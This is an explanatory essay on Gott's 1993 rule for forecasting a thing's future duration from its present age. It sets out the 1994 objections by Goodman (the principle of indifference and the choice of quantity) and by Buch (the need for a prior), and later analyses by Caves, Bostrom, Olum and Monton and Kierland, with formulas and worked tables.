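# Goodman's and Buch's 1994 objections to Gott's rule for predicting how long things last

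## Gott's rule and the 1994 letters in Nature

Gott's rule is a formula for predicting how much longer something will last from its age alone. J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, published it in *Nature* on 27 May 1993 as "Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects". He applied it to the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union, *Nature* itself and the human species, which he gave a 95 percent chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. In March 1994, *Nature* printed letters from three critics and a reply from Gott. Two of the critics, the biostatistician Steven N. Goodman and Peter Buch, doubted that a person who knows only a thing's age can make a numerical forecast. Later writers on the rule took up their objections again.

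### The Wall in 1969

Gott had the idea more than twenty years before he published it. In his *New Scientist* article *A grim reckoning* (1997), he recalled visiting the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969, while on holiday in Europe between graduating from Harvard and starting at Princeton. The wall was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, so he tried to predict how long the wall would last from its age alone.

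Gott reasoned that his visit had nothing to do with the Wall's history, so he could treat his arrival as a random moment in its life. A random moment has a 50 percent chance of falling in the middle half of that life. At the start of the middle half, one quarter of the life is over and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past. At the end, the future is a third as long as the past. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend that it had a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2.67 and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later, in November 1989, and he eventually wrote the argument up.

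Gott named his assumption the temporal Copernican principle, after an idea from astronomy. Copernicus moved the Earth out of the centre of the Universe, and astronomers later came to assume that their own location is not special. When Edwin Hubble observed about the same number of galaxies receding in every direction, they concluded that observers in any galaxy would see the same thing, not that our galaxy is at the centre of a great explosion. Gott extended this assumption from places to times, assuming that the moment of observation is not special relative to the thing observed.

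Gott's "end" is a little broader than destruction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* quotes a passage from the 1993 article in which the Wall's span also ends if no visitors remain to see it. The forecast is therefore strictly about how long people will be able to observe the thing. For the human species, this is the same as how long it will survive, because humans are the observers.

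### From a random moment to a forecast

Gott called his derivation the delta-t argument. The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), put it into symbols, and the steps below use his notation. Write $t_p$ for the present age of the thing, $t_f$ for its future duration and $T$ for its total duration, so that $T = t_p + t_f$. Gott assumes that the fraction $t_p/T$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It therefore falls in the middle 95 percent of that range with probability 0.95:

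$$P\left(0.025 < \frac{t_p}{T} < 0.975\right) = 0.95$$

Since 0.025 is 1/40 and 0.975 is 39/40, turning the fractions upside down (which reverses the inequalities) gives

$$\frac{40}{39} < \frac{T}{t_p} < 40.$$

But $T/t_p$ equals $1 + t_f/t_p$. Subtract 1 throughout and multiply by $t_p$:

$$\frac{t_p}{39} < t_f < 39\,t_p$$

The multiplier 39 applies at 95 percent confidence. For any confidence level $f$, the multiplier is $(1+f)/(1-f)$, which is 3 at the 50 percent level Gott used for the Berlin Wall.

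A more general form drops the interval and asks for the chance that the thing lasts at least $Y$ times as long again as it already has. The condition $t_f \ge Y t_p$ is the same as $T \ge (1+Y)t_p$, and that is the same as $t_p/T \le 1/(1+Y)$. A fraction spread evenly between 0 and 1 falls below $1/(1+Y)$ with probability $1/(1+Y)$, so

$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p) = \frac{1}{1+Y}.$$

Under Gott's rule, anything has an even chance of at least doubling its present age ($Y = 1$). The probability falls so slowly as $Y$ grows that the average future duration under the rule is infinite. For *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, Caves calculates a 1 in 5 chance of more than 492 further years of publication and a 1 in 20 chance of more than 2,337.

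The 1993 article also contains a second route to the same formula, which Caves describes. Take something that dies off as a radioactive atom does, at a constant rate $\lambda$, and suppose one comes across it at an unknown point in its life. Its past and its future are then independent of each other, and each exceeds a length $x$ with probability $e^{-\lambda x}$. The chance that the future is at least $Y$ times the past is

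$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t_p}\, e^{-\lambda Y t_p}\, dt_p = \frac{1}{1+Y}.$$

The rate cancels, so the result holds for both short-lived and long-lived things. But the integral averages over every age the thing might have, whereas the forecast for the Wall starts from one known age. Caves later emphasized this difference.

The table applies the rule to five of Gott's cases. Gott gave the 50 percent figures for the Wall and the 95 percent figures for human spaceflight, *Nature* and *Homo sapiens*. The other entries follow from the same multipliers.

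| Thing and date of observation | Present age | Future duration, 50 percent | Future duration, 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Wall, 1969 | 8 years | 2.67 to 24 years | 2.5 months to 312 years |
| Human spaceflight, 1993 | 32 years | 10.7 to 96 years | 10 months to 1,248 years |
| *Nature*, 1993 | 123 years | 41 to 369 years | 3.15 to 4,800 years |
| Stonehenge, 1969 | 3,868 years | 1,290 to 11,600 years | 99 to 151,000 years |
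| *Homo sapiens*, 1993 | 200,000 years | 67,000 to 600,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |

The upper limit of the rule's 95 percent interval is always 1,521 (39 × 39) times the lower limit, so a single correct prediction is weak evidence for the rule.

For *Homo sapiens*, adding the 200,000 years already past gives a total duration of roughly 205,000 to 8 million years. Gott thought it telling that this range resembles the record of other species. He put *Homo erectus* at 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals at 300,000 and the average mammal species at 2 million. He had not used any of these figures to calculate the range for *Homo sapiens*.

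### Where Gott would not use it

In the *New Scientist* article, Gott named some cases in which he would not apply the formula. A guest at a friend's wedding, five minutes into the marriage, should not expect it to end in about five more minutes, because the guest came to see it begin. Gott also excluded the Universe. Intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang, so their position in its history is not random.

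Gott's remaining restriction concerns actuarial data, meaning records of how long similar things have lasted. He said that where such data exist, one can do better by using them, and gave a person's lifespan as an example. He thought the formula most useful for something like the human race, because "we know only one human race" and have no table of lifespans for intelligent species.

Gott's papers differ on how firm this last restriction is. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) applied the formula to himself after all. He was 46.3 years old on the day the *Nature* article came out, so the formula gave him between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. In the same paper he compared two forecasts, as of that day, of how much longer Bill Clinton would be in office. The rule gave 3 to 4,953 more days, and the terms of earlier presidents gave 72 to 4,295. Gott likened the two ranges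 to the readings of a coarse telescope and a sharper one. The sharper telescope puts an X-ray source in a smaller box on the sky, but that does not make the bigger box wrong. On this view, actuarial data improve on the rule without invalidating it. Caves went further and concluded that Gott placed no restrictions on the rule, though Caves does not cite the *New Scientist* article, where the wedding and the Universe appear.

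The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, found the restriction puzzling for another reason. There is only one human race, but biologists know something about how long other species last, and Sober asked why that should not count as actuarial data for ours. The same goes for the Soviet Union, since historians know of other repressive regimes. In his 2007 paper, Gott did treat humanity as a random mammal species, with a mean duration of 2 million years, and got a 95 percent range of 50,000 to 7.4 million further years. Compared with the range from his own rule, the top end is almost the same but the bottom end is ten times higher, which matters if the worry is early extinction. Bostrom complained that Gott never said in any detail when the argument applies in practice, and the complaint seems fair, because nearly everything resembles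 something else whose duration is on record.

### Priors and posteriors

Probability theory has a standard way of combining what a person knew beforehand with a new observation, and much of the later dispute uses its vocabulary. A *prior* probability is the probability one gives a hypothesis before making the observation, and a *posterior* probability is the one it should have afterwards. Bayes's theorem connects them. For a hypothesis $H$ and an observation $X$,

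$$P(H \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(X)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, $P(H \mid X)$ is the posterior, and $P(X \mid H)$ is the *likelihood*, the chance of seeing $X$ if $H$ is true. To compare two hypotheses, one can ignore $P(X)$, which is the same for both, and multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods.

In his 2007 paper, Gott adapts an example from the philosopher John Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random and draw ball number 7. The prior odds are even, and the chance of drawing a 7 is 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000 from the large one, so the posterior odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the small urn, a probability of about 99 percent.

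Suppose only the prior changes, because your urn came from a warehouse that stocks a thousand large urns for every small one. Drawing the 7 still multiplies the odds on the small urn by 100, but they started at 1 to 1,000 and so rise only to 1 to 10, or about 9 percent. The large urn is now the better bet. A ball numbered 11 or higher would have shown that the urn was large whatever the prior, since the small urn contains no such ball.

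In Gott's problem, the number on the ball corresponds to the present age, and the number of balls in the urn corresponds to the total duration $T$. An age of eight years rules out every total duration under eight years, much as ball 11 rules out the small urn. Because durations vary continuously, the prior is a curve, the prior density $w(T)$. The area under it between two durations is the prior probability that $T$ lies between them. The delta-t argument does not include $w(T)$.

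### The letters of 10 March 1994

*Nature* published the whole exchange under the heading "Future prospects discussed", in volume 368, pages 106 to 108. Goodman's letter, *Future prospects discussed* (1994), is on pages 106 and 107 according to the publisher's record. Buch's letter is on pages 107 and 108, and Gott's reply is on page 108. The third critic was A. L. Mackay, whose letter is listed in a *Bibliography* of writing on anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers can infer from their own position. Bostrom cites Mackay's letter without describing it, and Caves and Gott do not mention it in their later accounts of the exchange, so these sources do not explain Mackay's objection.

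Goodman's text is easy to find because he posted it himself in 2007, in the comments on the journalist John Tierney's blog. A reader of a parallel discussion, *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007), noticed it there that July. The reposted text may not match the printed letter word for word. Both cite the same five works, but the printed letter lists all five as numbered references, while the reposted version lists four and cites Gott's article in the body of the text.

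The evidence for Buch's letter and Gott's reply is second-hand. Caves reports Buch's mathematics and Gott's answer to it, Sober reports Gott's answer to Goodman, and Gott looked back on his reply in 2007. None of them is a neutral reporter. Caves thought that Buch's analysis contained a mistake and that Gott had endorsed both, while Gott was defending his position against both Caves and Buch. The details of the 1993 article given above also come from Caves, from the passages Bostrom quotes and from Gott's later restatements.

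Goodman, then an associate professor of biostatistics and epidemiology at Johns Hopkins University, objected that Gott was relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. He argued that this principle can justify almost any forecast, depending on which quantity one applies it to. According to Caves, Buch objected that one cannot get a forecast from the assumption of a random moment of observation without a prior for the total duration. Gott answered Buch with a deliberately vague prior that leads to his rule. Sober reports that Gott replied to Goodman that some versions of the principle of indifference are valid, including his Copernican principle.

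## Goodman's objection: equal probability for which quantity?

Goodman objected to the first step of the delta-t argument. Gott in effect divides a lifetime into 40 equal segments and gives the present moment a 2.5 percent chance of falling in each. This applies the principle of indifference, and Goodman complained that it creates knowledge out of ignorance, since a person who starts with no information ends up with exact percentages.

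### An old principle and a coin

Goodman traced the principle back to Leibniz in the 17th century. Laplace, in the early 1800s, knew it as the principle of insufficient reason, and John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in the 1920s. Keynes distrusted it, and Goodman quotes his remark that people had used it to prove the existence of God from total ignorance and to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

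In one of Goodman's examples, a coin is tossed once and lands heads, and the principle can be made to give a probability of 2/3 that a second toss also lands heads. This result follows if you know nothing about the coin and so treat every possible chance of heads $p$, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Averaged over these values, the probability of one head is $\int_0^1 p\,dp = 1/2$ and the probability of two heads in a row is $\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = 1/3$. The probability of a second head, given the first, is therefore $(1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3$.

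This is less silly than Goodman makes it sound. A commenter on *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* pointed out that a head shows that the coin does not have two tails, and that after a thousand heads in a row anyone would suspect a trick. 2/3 is a bad answer for a coin from your pocket because you already know a lot about such coins. A worse problem is that if you know nothing about $p$, you also know nothing about $p^2$, the chance of two heads in a row. If you treat all values of $p^2$ as equally likely, the same calculation gives 3/4 instead of 2/3.

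The coin example also gives a result close to Gott's rule. After $n$ heads in $n$ tosses, an even spread over $p$ gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$ that the next $m$ tosses will all be heads. If each of *Nature*'s 123 years counts as a head, the probability of another 123 is 124/247, just over a half. Gott's rule gives exactly a half. Counting issues or days instead of years brings the two answers even closer.

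### Cubing the duration

Goodman then tried the same kind of switch on Gott's forecast for *Nature*. If we are completely uncertain about how long the journal will go on, he argued, we are equally uncertain about the cube of that time. So apply Gott's 95 percent interval to the cubes, and take cube roots:

$$\frac{t_p^3}{39} < t_f^3 < 39\,t_p^3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{t_p}{3.39} < t_f < 3.39\,t_p$$

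For a journal 123 years old, this gives about 36 to 417 more years, compared with Gott's 3.15 to 4,800. Goodman's reposted copy of the letter gives 42 to 483 years, which would fit an age of about 142. This error may not be in the printed letter, and it does not affect the argument.

The same argument works for powers other than the cube. Applying the rule to $n$th powers reduces the multiplier from 39 to $39^{1/n}$. With the hundredth power, *Nature* should last another 119 to 128 years, and as $n$ grows the forecast narrows toward exactly 123 years. Roots widen the forecast. With cube roots, *Nature* should last between another 18 hours and another 7.3 million years. Still higher roots approach Goodman's other extreme, 95 percent confidence that the future duration lies between zero and infinity.

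Goodman uses the same symbol $T$ for both the unknown future and the known past, which makes it hard to see what he is assuming. His interval follows if the quantity $t_p^3/(t_p^3+t_f^3)$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. That is an odd quantity to treat as uniformly distributed. It gives the present a 93 percent chance of falling in the middle half of the lifetime, compared with 50 percent under Gott's rule, and makes the exact midpoint the most probable position.

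To copy Gott's own step more closely, one would cube the fraction $t_p/T$ and assume that the result is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then, with 95 percent probability,

$$0.025 < \left(\frac{t_p}{T}\right)^3 < 0.975,$$

so $t_p/T$ lies between 0.292 and 0.9916, and the future duration lies between 0.0085 and 2.42 times the present age. This assumption favours late positions in the lifetime. Raising the power here pushes the forecast towards an immediate end, whereas in Goodman's version it pushes the forecast towards "exactly as long again".

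| Quantity spread evenly from 0 to 1 | *Nature*'s future, 95 percent | Even chance of lasting at least | Most probable position in the lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_p/T$ (Gott) | 3.15 to 4,800 years | 123 years | None |
| $t_p^3/(t_p^3+t_f^3)$ (Goodman) | 36 to 417 years | 123 years | The midpoint |
| $(t_p/T)^3$ | 1 to 298 years | 32 years | The end |

Both ways of cubing support Goodman's general point, because the same claim of ignorance leads to three different forecasts. The prior $1/T$, which Gott offered in his answer to Buch, keeps its form when $T$ is cubed. But it doesn't help us choose between the rows, because combining it with any of these assumptions gives that row's forecast. Anyone who prefers Gott's row needs a reason for spreading probability evenly over years.

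### Is a random moment the same as ignorance?

Gott replied to Goodman by appealing to the Copernican principle, which he considered a valid use of indifference. Sober objected that Gott turns a negative claim, that our position in time is not special, into the positive claim that we can treat the present as a random draw from the lifetime. A commenter on *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* likewise objected that "nothing special" about any of the possible times does not mean that they are all equally likely.

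Still, I think there is more to Gott's reply than his critics allowed.

Goodman described a person who is completely uncertain about how long a thing will last. Gott's first step concerns only where the present falls within the lifetime, however long that lifetime is. A commenter on the philosopher Brian Weatherson's 2007 blog post *Against the Copernicans* observed that you can know someone drew a raffle ticket at random without knowing how many tickets there are. In the raffle, you can assign equal probabilities because you know how the draw works.

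For the Berlin Wall, Gott had some knowledge of this kind. Caves states the temporal Copernican principle as a symmetry in which your information would be the same if the thing's whole history moved earlier or later while the time of your observation stayed fixed. Gott went to Europe in 1969 because he had just graduated. He would presumably have gone that same summer if East Germany had built the Wall three years earlier or later. All starting dates are then equally likely, so if a wall with a given lifespan is standing when he arrives, he is equally likely to find it at any age within that lifespan.

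This symmetry does single out clock time. If the Wall had been started a year earlier, its age would be one year greater, whether it was one year old or eight, but its cubed age would be greater by 7 in the first case and by 217 in the second. An even spread over starting dates therefore gives an even spread over ages, but not over their cubes. So Goodman's cubes do not refute the random-moment assumption where the symmetry holds. But whether a forecast follows once the age is known depends on the prior for $T$, and Caves thought the symmetry gave no help there.

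But the symmetry is a fact about Gott's travel plans, and other cases may lack it. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland defend much of Gott's reasoning with a story about a park full of geysers. A ranger takes a visitor to see a geyser shoot purple liquid, which it does exactly once in each eruption. The visitor has no idea whether this tends to happen early or late. Monton and Kierland conclude that Gott's argument applies to this geyser as well as to any other in the park, even though the visitor came to see a special event. In their view, only a *temporally* special moment, such as the start of an eruption, rules the argument out.

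Their example shows that an interesting moment can still be uninformative. It also raises Goodman's question again. The ranger timed the visit by the geyser, so if the eruption had come an hour later, the visit would have too, and Caves's symmetry no longer holds. With only ignorance to go on, the visitor could just as well assume that the purple moment is uniformly distributed over the cube of the elapsed fraction.

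Weatherson found a further difficulty, which arises even when all the durations are in ordinary time. Suppose play A has been running for 100 weeks and play B for 10. Gott's rule gives B an even chance of running for another 10 weeks. The two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so the rule gives them an even chance of running together for another 10. Since both can be running only if B is, the equal probabilities imply that A is certain to be running in 10 weeks if B is. The same reasoning applies to any future date, but nothing about the two plays justifies that certainty.

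A commenter replied that someone who sees both plays running has not sampled A's life at random, because the observation could not have been made during the 90 weeks when A ran alone. Another commenter answered that a theatregoer who knows only about A could still apply the rule to it, and that B and the pair would get the same probability in any case. Weatherson's argument shows that one cannot assume by default that a moment is random with respect to everything one can name, so Gott needs evidence about how the observation came about. The argument does not rule out that a moment can be random with respect to a play.

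### Years or births

Gott visited the Wall from outside its history, but nobody can observe human history from outside. A person's place in it depends on when they are born, and births are far more frequent in some centuries than in others. Gott used this fact himself in *New Scientist*, writing that you are likely to live in a century of high population because most people are born in such centuries. If so, a randomly chosen person is more likely to live in some years than in others.

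In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom therefore measures human history on a "population clock", which advances by one unit with each birth. He puts births so far at about 60 billion, so Gott's 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion further births.

For our species, Goodman's switch of quantity has a practical meaning. If the number of births per year had grown as the square of the time since our species began, the running total of births would have grown as the cube. A random place among all births would then make $(t_p/T)^3$ uniform, which is the last row of the table above. Actual growth has been much more concentrated in recent times. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, an essay that counts person-years (one person living for one year), says that more than 20 percent of all person-years so far have come since 1900. It estimates that a population of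 7 billion would match the total so far in about 200 years.

The next table applies Gott's rule on each scale. It assumes 13 billion births over the coming century, or 130 million a year, and a constant population of 7 billion for the person-years scale.

| What one counts | Total so far | Added in the next century | Chance of an end within the century | Even chance of an end within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
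| Years | 200,000 | 100 | 0.05 percent | 200,000 years |
| Births | 60 billion | 13 billion | 18 percent | About 460 years |
| Person-years | About 1.4 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 33 percent | About 200 years |

Counting births instead of years makes extinction within a century more than 350 times as probable. Better demographic figures would not close the gap. Nearly all past births went unrecorded, so estimates of their number vary. Bostrom's figure of 60 billion dates from around 2000, and some estimates are about twice as high. With 120 billion past births, the probability of extinction within a century falls from 18 percent to 10 percent, which is still about 200 times the probability calculated from years.

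Unlike the forecast in years, the forecast in births also depends on future population. Bostrom calculates that counting births gives a 75 percent chance of extinction within 1,200 years if the population levels off at 12 billion and people live for 80 years. Counting years gives 0.6 percent for the same period. If the population shrinks sharply, or people come to live much longer, the forecast in births is compatible with survival for millions of years.

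When people treat their own position as a random draw from a set, later writers call that set a *reference class*. Goodman's letter does not use the term, but for the human species, his question about which quantity to treat as evenly distributed becomes a question about the reference class. Sober raises it when he compares Gott's argument with John Leslie's doomsday argument, which treats a person as a random draw from all humans who ever exist. The two sampling assumptions are compatible only if birthdates are spread evenly over the whole duration of the species. Sober rejects both assumptions, so he does not choose between them.

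Gott used both scales in the same *New Scientist* article, counting years to predict the survival of the species and people to estimate the chance that humans will colonize the whole Galaxy. Colonization would multiply the population by about a billion, which would place you among the first billionth of all humans, so he put the chance at about one in a billion. If he had counted people in both cases, his lower limit for the survival of the species would have been 1.5 billion births, or about 12 years at 130 million births a year, instead of 5,100 years.

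## Buch's objection: a forecast needs a prior

Suppose Goodman's question has an answer, and the present is equally likely to fall in any year of a thing's life. Buch objected that no forecast follows from this alone. Caves, who reports the objection, traces it to one step in the delta-t argument. Gott starts with the chance of a given age when the total duration $T$ is known, and ends with the chance of a given total duration when the age $t_p$ is known. These two chances can differ, even though the inequalities are the same in both and the step looks like algebra.

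One of Caves's examples shows how much the two can differ. Terrorists lock you in a room and tell you that they will start a timer at some point in the next 24 hours, and that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes after it starts. They drug you, and you wake to find the timer ticking. Before you see the dial, you are equally likely to be at any point in the half hour, so the chance that at least ten minutes remain is 2/3. Then you see that the dial shows that 20 minutes have passed. You now know that you have exactly ten minutes left, but Gott's rule still gives a 2/3 chance of at least ten more minutes and a 1/3 chance of at least forty.

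### Adding the prior

To get from ages to durations, one needs Bayes's theorem, and the theorem needs a prior $w(T)$. If ages are spread evenly, the likelihood of the observed age is $1/T$ for any total duration longer than that age, and zero for any shorter one. Multiplying by the prior gives

$$p(T \mid t_p) \propto \frac{w(T)}{T} \quad \text{for } T \ge t_p.$$

In a made-up case, three quarters of all walls stand for 10 years and the rest for 100. You come across a wall that is 8 years old. A short-lived wall spends a tenth of its life in its ninth year and a long-lived one spends a hundredth, so the age multiplies the odds on a short-lived wall by 10, from 3 to 1 up to 30 to 1. On this calculation, the chance that the wall stands for another eight years is 1/31. Gott's rule gives 1/2, whatever you know about how long walls last.

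To get Gott's rule at every age, $w(T)$ has to be $1/T$. The posterior is then $t_p/T^2$ for durations above $t_p$, and

$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p \mid t_p) = \int_{(1+Y)t_p}^{\infty} \frac{t_p}{T^2}\,dT = \frac{1}{1+Y}.$$

Buch objected that this prior is *improper*, meaning that its total is infinite, so it cannot be scaled to sum to one. It gives the same weight to every tenfold range of durations, so 1 to 10 minutes gets as much as 1,000 to 10,000 years, and there are infinitely many such ranges, both shorter and longer. Gott replied that this is not a problem because the posterior does sum to one. Caves thought this part of the reply correct, and Monton and Kierland agree. They add that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi built a system of probability that can handle improper priors, but they acknowledge that other philosophers reject such priors.

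Gott called $1/T$ the appropriate "vague" prior for someone who knows nothing about the size of a duration. It is usually called the Jeffreys prior, after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, and the best argument for it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If you have no idea of the time scale, multiplying every duration by some factor $\alpha$ leaves your information unchanged. The prior must then satisfy $w(\alpha T) = w(T)/\alpha$, and only $1/T$ does. Gott himself argued that any intelligent observer could use this prior, and that if they all did, their results would agree with the Copernican principle. Monton and Kierland point out that this is circular for anyone who wants independent support for the delta-t argument.

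In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the physicist Olum (2000) objected that nobody holds such a prior about ordinary things. Gott had suggested cutting the prior off at a tiny duration and at an enormous one, $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ years. The prior then covers about five million tenfold ranges, and only five of them lie between one year and 100,000 years. On the day East Germany built the Berlin Wall, this prior would have given the Wall about a one in a million chance of a lifetime between those limits. The cut-off hardly affects Gott's forecast, since the posterior gives very little weight to enormous durations. But Olum's example shows that the prior poorly describes what anyone believed about the Wall in 1961.

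Monton and Kierland found that the $1/T$ prior keeps Gott's rule consistent when someone applies it twice to the same thing. When a geyser is 10 minutes old, the rule gives it a 1/2 chance of reaching 20 minutes and a 1/4 chance of reaching 40. If it reaches 20, ordinary updating raises the chance of reaching 40 to 1/2, which is also the chance the rule gives when applied at 20 minutes.

### An atom that does not age

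Buch's counterexample was exponential decay, in which a thing has the same chance of ending in the next minute however old it is. Its age therefore shouldn't affect the forecast, but Gott's rule bases the forecast on age. Caves gives a numerical example. An atom has an excited state with a mean life of 20 minutes, and you learn that it entered this state 15 minutes ago. Gott's rule gives a 1/5 chance that it stays excited for another hour, since an hour is four times as long as it has already been excited. The decay law gives $e^{-60/20}$, or about 0.05. The rule's 95 percent interval for the remaining time runs from 23 seconds to 9.75 hours, while the decay law gives a 95 percent chance that the atom decays within an hour.

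Gott conceded that his method does not apply when the decay rate is known. He claimed it only for an atom whose mean life $\tau$ is unknown, with a vague prior of $1/\tau$. Averaging the decay law over that prior gives

$$w(T) = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{-T/\tau}\,\frac{d\tau}{\tau} = \frac{1}{T},$$

the prior he needed. Caves remarked that the result is no longer an exponential decay at all. If you don't know the rate, an atom that has survived for a long time is probably one of the slow ones, so its age now tells you something about its future.

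### The missing factor

As Caves reports it, the calculation that Buch proposed and Gott accepted contains a further mistake, unrelated to the choice of prior. In Olum's version of the atom example, the mean life $\tau$ is known, so the right prior is $e^{-T/\tau}/\tau$, which the calculation turns into a posterior proportional to $e^{-T/\tau}/T$. For Caves's atom, this posterior gives a chance of about 0.015 of lasting another hour instead of the true 0.05, and since the prior is correct, the error must come from the formula.

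The likelihood $1/T$ assumes that you make your observation while the thing exists. But a random moment can also fall before the thing begins or after it ends, and it is more likely to fall within a long life than a short one. Suppose builders in the made-up case put up 30 short-lived walls and 10 long-lived ones every century, at random dates. On average, 3 short-lived walls and 10 long-lived ones are standing at any time. Finding a wall still standing therefore changes the odds that it is short-lived from 3:1 to 3:10. Learning that it is 8 years old multiplies those odds by 10, which brings them back to 3:1. The chance that the wall lasts another eight years is therefore 1/4 rather than 1/31.

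In general, finding the thing in progress multiplies the prior by $T$, and learning its age divides it by $T$ again. What remains is

$$p(T \mid t_p) = \frac{w(T)}{Q(t_p)} \quad \text{for } T \ge t_p,$$

where $Q(t_p)$ is the prior probability of lasting at least as long as $t_p$. This is the original prior with the shorter durations removed and the rest scaled up. You would get the same answer by watching one wall from the day of its construction. After eight years you would rule out anything shorter, and you would have no reason to change your mind about the rest. When Caves returned to the subject in 2008, he called the earlier calculation "dead wrong" and the factor of $T$ "not optional".

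The correction undermines Gott's answer to Buch. With the prior $1/T$, the posterior is now proportional to $1/T$ for all durations above $t_p$, so its total is infinite. Gott had defended using an improper prior because it led to a proper posterior, but it no longer does. His rule now requires a prior of $1/T^2$, and *How to Select Observers* (2020) also accepts this. Under this prior, a thing's risk of ending per unit of time is one divided by its age, so a 100-year-old journal has a 1 percent risk per year. Caves found that $1/T^2$ is independently justified by ignorance of scale. It is the right prior if stretching the past and future of a thing in progress by the same factor would not change your information about it.

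Caves accepted the formula $1/(1+Y)$ for things whose age you don't know, like the timer before you see the dial. If you know only that a thing is in progress, there is an even chance that it is in the first half of its life, whatever the prior. But to turn the formula into a forecast in years you need the age, and once you know the age, the answer depends on the prior.

Caves illustrated this with the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old. He supposed that an established periodical faces risks on the timescale of a human lifetime, which he took to be 60 years, and compared three assumptions about how the risk of closure changes with age.

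| Yearly risk of closure | Chance of 123 more years | Chance of 492 more years |
|---|---|---|
| One divided by the age (Gott's rule) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Falls with age, but more slowly | 0.305 | 0.029 |
| Constant, with a mean of 60 years | 0.129 | 0.0003 |

Caves did not insist on any of these figures. But the chance of another 492 years differs by a factor of more than 700 between the first row and the last. All three rows use the same age, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

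### Who noticed it

Caves and Olum disagree about how much of this Buch had already seen. Caves says Buch suggested the calculation without the factor. Olum credits Buch's letter with both objections, the missing prior and the missing factor, and says he took the name "anthropic factor" from it. The name is good evidence that the letter discussed the factor in some form. Perhaps Buch first set out the calculation on Gott's terms and then said what it lacked, which would explain both accounts.

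Bostrom says in a note to *The Doomsday Argument* that he made both points in a 1997 paper and that Caves rediscovered them independently. His *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) gives a related example, with people in place of durations. Three buildings each hold 100 sleepers and a fourth holds 3. An experimenter picks one building at random and wakes everyone in it. If you wake up, the chance that you are in a full building rises from 75 to 99 percent. If you then find that you are on the second floor, where every building has someone, it falls back to 75 percent.

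Bostrom also worked out that the factor would be unnecessary only if you were sure to make your observation during the thing's life, whenever it began and however long it lasted. Gott's visit to Berlin did not meet this condition. If the Wall had come down in 1965, he would presumably still have gone to Europe in 1969 and found no wall.

### Monton and Kierland's defence

Bradley Monton at first criticised Gott. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) argued, among other things, that some versions of the argument are incompatible with Bayesian updating. In January 2005, Monton added a note to the paper's web page saying that he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right", and he and Kierland published their defence of it in 2006.

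Monton and Kierland's main reply to Caves and Olum is that Gott's prior may describe a different set of things from Caves's. Caves's $w(T)$ describes everything of a given kind that ever exists, so it must be multiplied by $T$ before it applies to something found in progress. Gott may have meant his $1/T$ to describe only things that exist now, in which case it already includes that factor. Monton and Kierland think either reading is permissible, and that it is reasonable to assume ignorance of scale about things that exist now.

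Gott's atom with an unknown decay rate shows how much depends on this. If the prior $1/\tau$ describes all atoms that ever enter the excited state, the factor of $T$ applies and there is no proper posterior. Suppose instead that it describes atoms found in progress. For a given $\tau$, the joint density of an atom's past and future is then $e^{-(t_p+t_f)/\tau}/\tau^2$, and averaging over the prior gives

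$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\tau^2}\,e^{-(t_p+t_f)/\tau}\,\frac{d\tau}{\tau} = \frac{1}{(t_p+t_f)^2}.$$

For a fixed age, this gives Gott's rule exactly. Caves accepted the mathematics and noted in 2008 that a prior of $1/T$ for things in progress is equivalent to a prior of $1/T^2$ for all things.

So the defence supports Gott's formula and his choice of $1/T$, but not his derivation. The forecast now depends on the assumption that you have no idea how long things of this kind last, rather than on the randomness of the moment, and that assumption needs its own support in each case. Gott told The New York Times in 2000 that the formula may be the best estimate available when "prior information is weak", and Caves wrote that it is the best bet when you cannot identify any time scale. They disagreed about how often this happens. Caves thought that human institutions plainly have time scales, such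 as the 30 years of a generation. Monton and Kierland concede that Jaynes's argument for $1/T$ is "not typically applicable in practice", since we usually know at least an upper limit, such as the lifetime of the Sun for anything on Earth.

To show that the rule is still reasonable under real ignorance, Monton and Kierland imagine two geysers, one that has been spouting for minutes and one for years. Most people would be more surprised to see the second one stop. Monton and Kierland imagine Sober replying that, for all we know, nearly every geyser lasts just a little longer than the second one has. They answer that there are many more possibilities in which its end would be surprising. But they admit that some of the surprise may instead come from inferring that something long-lived, like an Egyptian pyramid, must be sturdy. That inference draws on what we know about how things last, so to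 the extent that it explains the surprise, the geysers do not support a prior of pure ignorance.

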